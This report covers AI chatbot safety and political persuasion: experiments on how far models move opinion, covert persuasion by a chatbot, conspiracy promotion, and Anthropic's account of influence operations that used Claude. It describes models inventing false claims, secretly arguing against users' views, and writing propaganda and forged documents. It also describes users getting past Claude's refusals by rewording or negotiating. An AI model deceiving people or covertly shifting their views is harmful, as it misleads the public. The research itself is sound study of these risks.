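OpenAI's models have improved, at least on its own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of the new version's answers met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about which answers were acceptable, so part of the remaining shortfall may reflect disagreement about what to say. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

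By May 2026, ChatGPT could also use warning signs from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that a separate model writes when it detects a serious risk, and that the company keeps for a limited time. The Raines blame ChatGPT's memory for deepening Adam's dependence, but these summaries use memory as a safeguard. If someone talks about suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question on Tuesday, ChatGPT should now answer more carefully.

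OpenAI reports that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe.

The 15-year-old whose parents sued in October died in April 2026, after most of these changes but before OpenAI announced the safety summaries. Investigators can use the case to check whether ChatGPT had the user's age, whether it detected the danger, and whether its answers got worse as the conversations went on, though one death can't show whether the changes reduced the overall risk.

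## Persuasion and political opinion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. The claims were easy to notice because they were unrelated to the questions. If a chatbot made political arguments only when they were relevant to the conversation, people might not notice, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could secretly try to shift public opinion.

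If an attempt to shift political opinion through an AI model worked, there might be no victim to identify, because each person's views would change only slightly. But researchers can still measure the average change with randomised experiments.

### From one conversation to a whole population

The effect of persuasive conversations on public opinion is roughly

average change in opinion = r × m × k

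- r is the share of people who ever have such a conversation.
- m is how far it moves the average person who has one, in points on a 100-point scale.
- k is the share of that movement still left when it matters, such as on election day.

Most experiments pay people to have the conversation, which sets r to 1, and measure opinions immediately afterwards, which sets k to 1. They measure m well but are weak evidence of how much chatbots would affect an election. The product also overstates how much influence chatbots add, because a campaign without them would spend its money on something else, and rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might partly cancel each other out.

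### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 and Grok 3 moved them 9.1.

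The researchers also found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points, which is reassuring for anyone worried about messages tailored to each voter's weaknesses. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version thought to be the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training.

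Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference to their persuasiveness. Another method used a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

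The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which moved them 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values did less well. But claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive choices would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

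Lying doesn't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may just run out of good ones.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments also found only a small effect from tailoring. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found in those experiments that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The British result deserves more weight because the experiments were larger, but the advantage of conversation may depend on the topic and on how people use it.

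### Voters and candidates

People's opinions of a presidential candidate they have heard about for years are harder to change. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average effect of 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

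The effects were larger elsewhere. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinions by 10 points or more, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it.

These are changes in how strongly people say they prefer a candidate, and many of them would not change a vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means certain support for Harris will still vote for Trump. But these changes are large by the standards of politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

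The chatbots were supposed to stick to the facts, and mostly did. But in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this might have put some on their guard, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

### Against debaters and canvassers

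*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with increasingly skilled people. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Persuader | Average movement, in points |
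|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI's average. But the AI lost its entire advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without that limit, it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Across all the humans and models, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Participants who read more false claims were barely more likely to think that their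 partner had made things up.

This advantage might be smaller in speech, where nobody can say 300 words in a second. It might also be smaller between people who know each other.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did with a small sum as well as what they said they believed.

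### How long the change lasts

In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that Lin and colleagues found about a third remained. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Four and a half months later, people who had given more after talking to an AI were no more generous than others.

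So *k* is about 0.4 after one month and 0.15 after ten. Any effect after ten months is remarkable for a single conversation with a stranger, but a campaign that wanted to keep most of the initial effect would have to persuade people repeatedly or shortly before they voted.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Researchers knew very little about *r* until late 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary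 chatbot during that time, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. The open conversation moved a net 21% of people to the chatbot's side, while eight weeks of hidden argument moved a net 1%, with a plausible range of −1.6% to 3.7%. A more sensitive index of three questions detected an effect of the hidden argument, but it was about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

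One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the hidden-argument group never saw it mentioned. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers tried to increase them by showing everyone an economic news story and suggesting economic topics to discuss. They had also picked basic income because it relates to jobs and money, which people often ask about. Abortion, by comparison, came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

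The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain why they weren't more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many hidden arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is much less persuasive than several minutes of evidence on one subject.

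The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect right away, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old when they measured theirs. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden arguments had about three times their overall effect, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

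Users were also slightly more likely than people who had the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also risk losing customers and being caught. Outsiders could test for this by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

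### Putting the numbers together

Suppose that 5% of voters have one conversation with a persuasive AI a month before an election, that it moves them 13 points, and that 40% of the change lasts. The average change among all voters is

0.05 × 13 × 0.4 = 0.26 points

If the same conversations happened ten months before the election, the effect would be about 0.1 points. If every voter had one of these conversations a month before the election, the effect would be 5.2 points, which could decide many elections.

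The result therefore depends mostly on *r*, which is the least certain of the three. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who bring up politics with a chatbot may also have more interest in it and firmer opinions than average, so *m* could be lower for them than for paid volunteers.

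Campaigns can raise the subject with voters themselves. American campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and an AI could answer everyone who replied. The hidden-argument experiment didn't test this, so its result is no reason to worry less about it. But many people ignore such messages, and few who reply are likely to talk for as long as participants did in the experiments.

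### Whether safeguards make a difference

Most political persuasion does not require a jailbreak, because tasks such as arguing for a tax cut are legitimate. A model that refused them would be less useful to students and speechwriters as well as to propagandists. Safeguards are more relevant when the claim is false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to make only accurate claims. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

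| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the conspiracy when told to | Change in belief, in points | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

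Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little or no difference, because they hardly ever stopped it from promoting a conspiracy theory. Better defenses against jailbreaks would not have prevented this, since the model complied without being jailbroken. Safeguards can work, however. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward.

An instruction to be accurate cut the effect by about two-thirds without making the model much worse at arguing against conspiracies. But anyone running a disinformation campaign would leave that instruction out. It also doesn't stop a model from misleading people with true statements, for example by listing suspicious facts and omitting the ordinary explanation. And if a well-guarded chatbot refuses to help, a campaign can train an open-weight model to be persuasive, as the small model in the *Science*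 study shows.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered false belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. Outside a laboratory, though, few people would get a correction straight after being misled.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by only about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and those increases could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but if real posts follow the same pattern, a false belief may spread less than the models' effect on individuals suggests.

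### What influence operations did with Claude

An influence operation is a campaign whose organisers hide their identity while trying to sway opinion. Anthropic described nine of them in September 2026 and rated most on the Breakout Scale, where a higher category means wider exposure. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Some of Claude's tasks | Category |
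|---|---|---|
| Supporters of Kenya's government | Writing batches of 50 tweets that looked spontaneous | One |
| A French advertising agency with clients of differing politics | Writing and slanting at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Building software to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
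| An exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonating a real activist and scripting invented Iranians | Two |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Writing campaign plans, manuals and posts | Three |
| One person supporting a party in Bangladesh | Inventing at least 300 news stories for videos | Three |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood linked to UAE officials | Ghost-writing UN testimony and files on critics | Three |
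| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Writing radio scripts and staff contracts, and forging government documents | Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Writing articles, captions and voiceovers | Not rated |

Claude sometimes refused requests. When a user asked it to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude declined, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. When it objected to defamatory material about a Malaysian politician, the user negotiated milder wording. In the Russian state media case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to present them as confirmed. Much of the other work was ordinary editing, recognisable as propaganda only to someone who knew who was paying for it.

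These cases are observed misuse. The Breakout Scale measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it did. Similarly, OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, rated none of the five operations it described above Category Two. Those operations were connected with Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company.

### Why so much output reached so few people

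A model can write 8,913 articles, but it can't get people to read them. The French agency's sites were new, and its articles got attention mainly from its own fake accounts. New fake accounts have no followers, and social networks look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Even if they miss a group, its posts compete with everything else people could be reading. Propagandists had plenty of text before chatbots existed, so cheaper text lowers their costs but doesn't solve their main problem, which is finding readers.

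The low ratings also partly reflect how Anthropic finds these operations. It often sees them while someone is still building them, and it stopped several before they had an audience. Some of those might otherwise have grown. Anthropic also can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources to judge how far it spread.

The Russian operations reached more people because they already had a way to distribute their content. In the Central African Republic, an FM station founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, broadcast it daily. The station existed before Claude and could have hired writers, so Claude may have mattered least in the operations with the largest audiences. Claude probably made these operations cheaper and let each employee do more, but nobody has shown that it brought them more listeners or made their listeners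 more convinced.

A small audience can still matter if it contains the right people. The Iranian exile group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then hold political conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. This is the only one of the nine operations that Anthropic describes as using live conversation, the format that works best in experiments. The group also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, which could endanger them as a government's surveillance files could. Testimony to the UN Human Rights Council also needs to convince only a few diplomats, though Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the speeches Claude wrote.

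Banning accounts has limited effect when the organisers can switch models. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

### Slow damage to knowledge and trust

Many people worry more about the effects over decades than about any one election. If chatbots often tell people plausible falsehoods and fake newsrooms fill the internet, people may stop agreeing on basic facts or stop believing anything. Websites planted to mislead chatbots could make this more likely. A few models answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, so one model's mistake can reach far more people than one newspaper's.

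Experiments support parts of this argument. People are bad at noticing false claims during a conversation, and in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants trusted AI more after it had misled them. But the same experiments found that models can also talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among people who talked to the model without safeguards, belief shifted by at least 40 points for 16% when it argued against their theory and for 7% when it argued in favor. If most chatbots give accurate answers most of the time, they could leave people better informed than the news and gossip they replace.

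These studies cover single conversations or a few weeks of use, so none of them measures how years of use affect a society. A decline in public trust would be hard to attribute to chatbots, because trust in governments and the press was falling in many countries long before chatbots existed. Comparing heavy users with other people would have the same problem as in research on loneliness, because the two groups differ in other ways. Researchers could randomly offer some people a free chatbot subscription for a few years, then regularly test what all participants know and ask whom they trust. This experiment would still miss the effect on people who don't use chatbots but read what chatbots have written.

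Slow damage is plausible but not established, because nobody has measured it. The small effects found so far don't rule it out, since they are effects on one opinion at a time.

### What the EU ban requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. To show that a system falls under the ban, a regulator has to establish that

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
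- these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The law also covers effects on groups, so an experiment showing an average change could be useful evidence even if nobody could say which individuals had changed.

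Some harms in other areas would fit these conditions fairly well. A chatbot that poses as a human lover and gets people to pay for messages deceives them about something important, and they lose money as a result. Political persuasion fits much less well. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate evidence is probably improving people's ability to decide. One that secretly follows an instruction to argue against its users' views is arguably deceptive. But a regulator relying on the eight-week experiment would still have to show that a shift of about 1% in support for basic income had changed a decision and caused significant harm.
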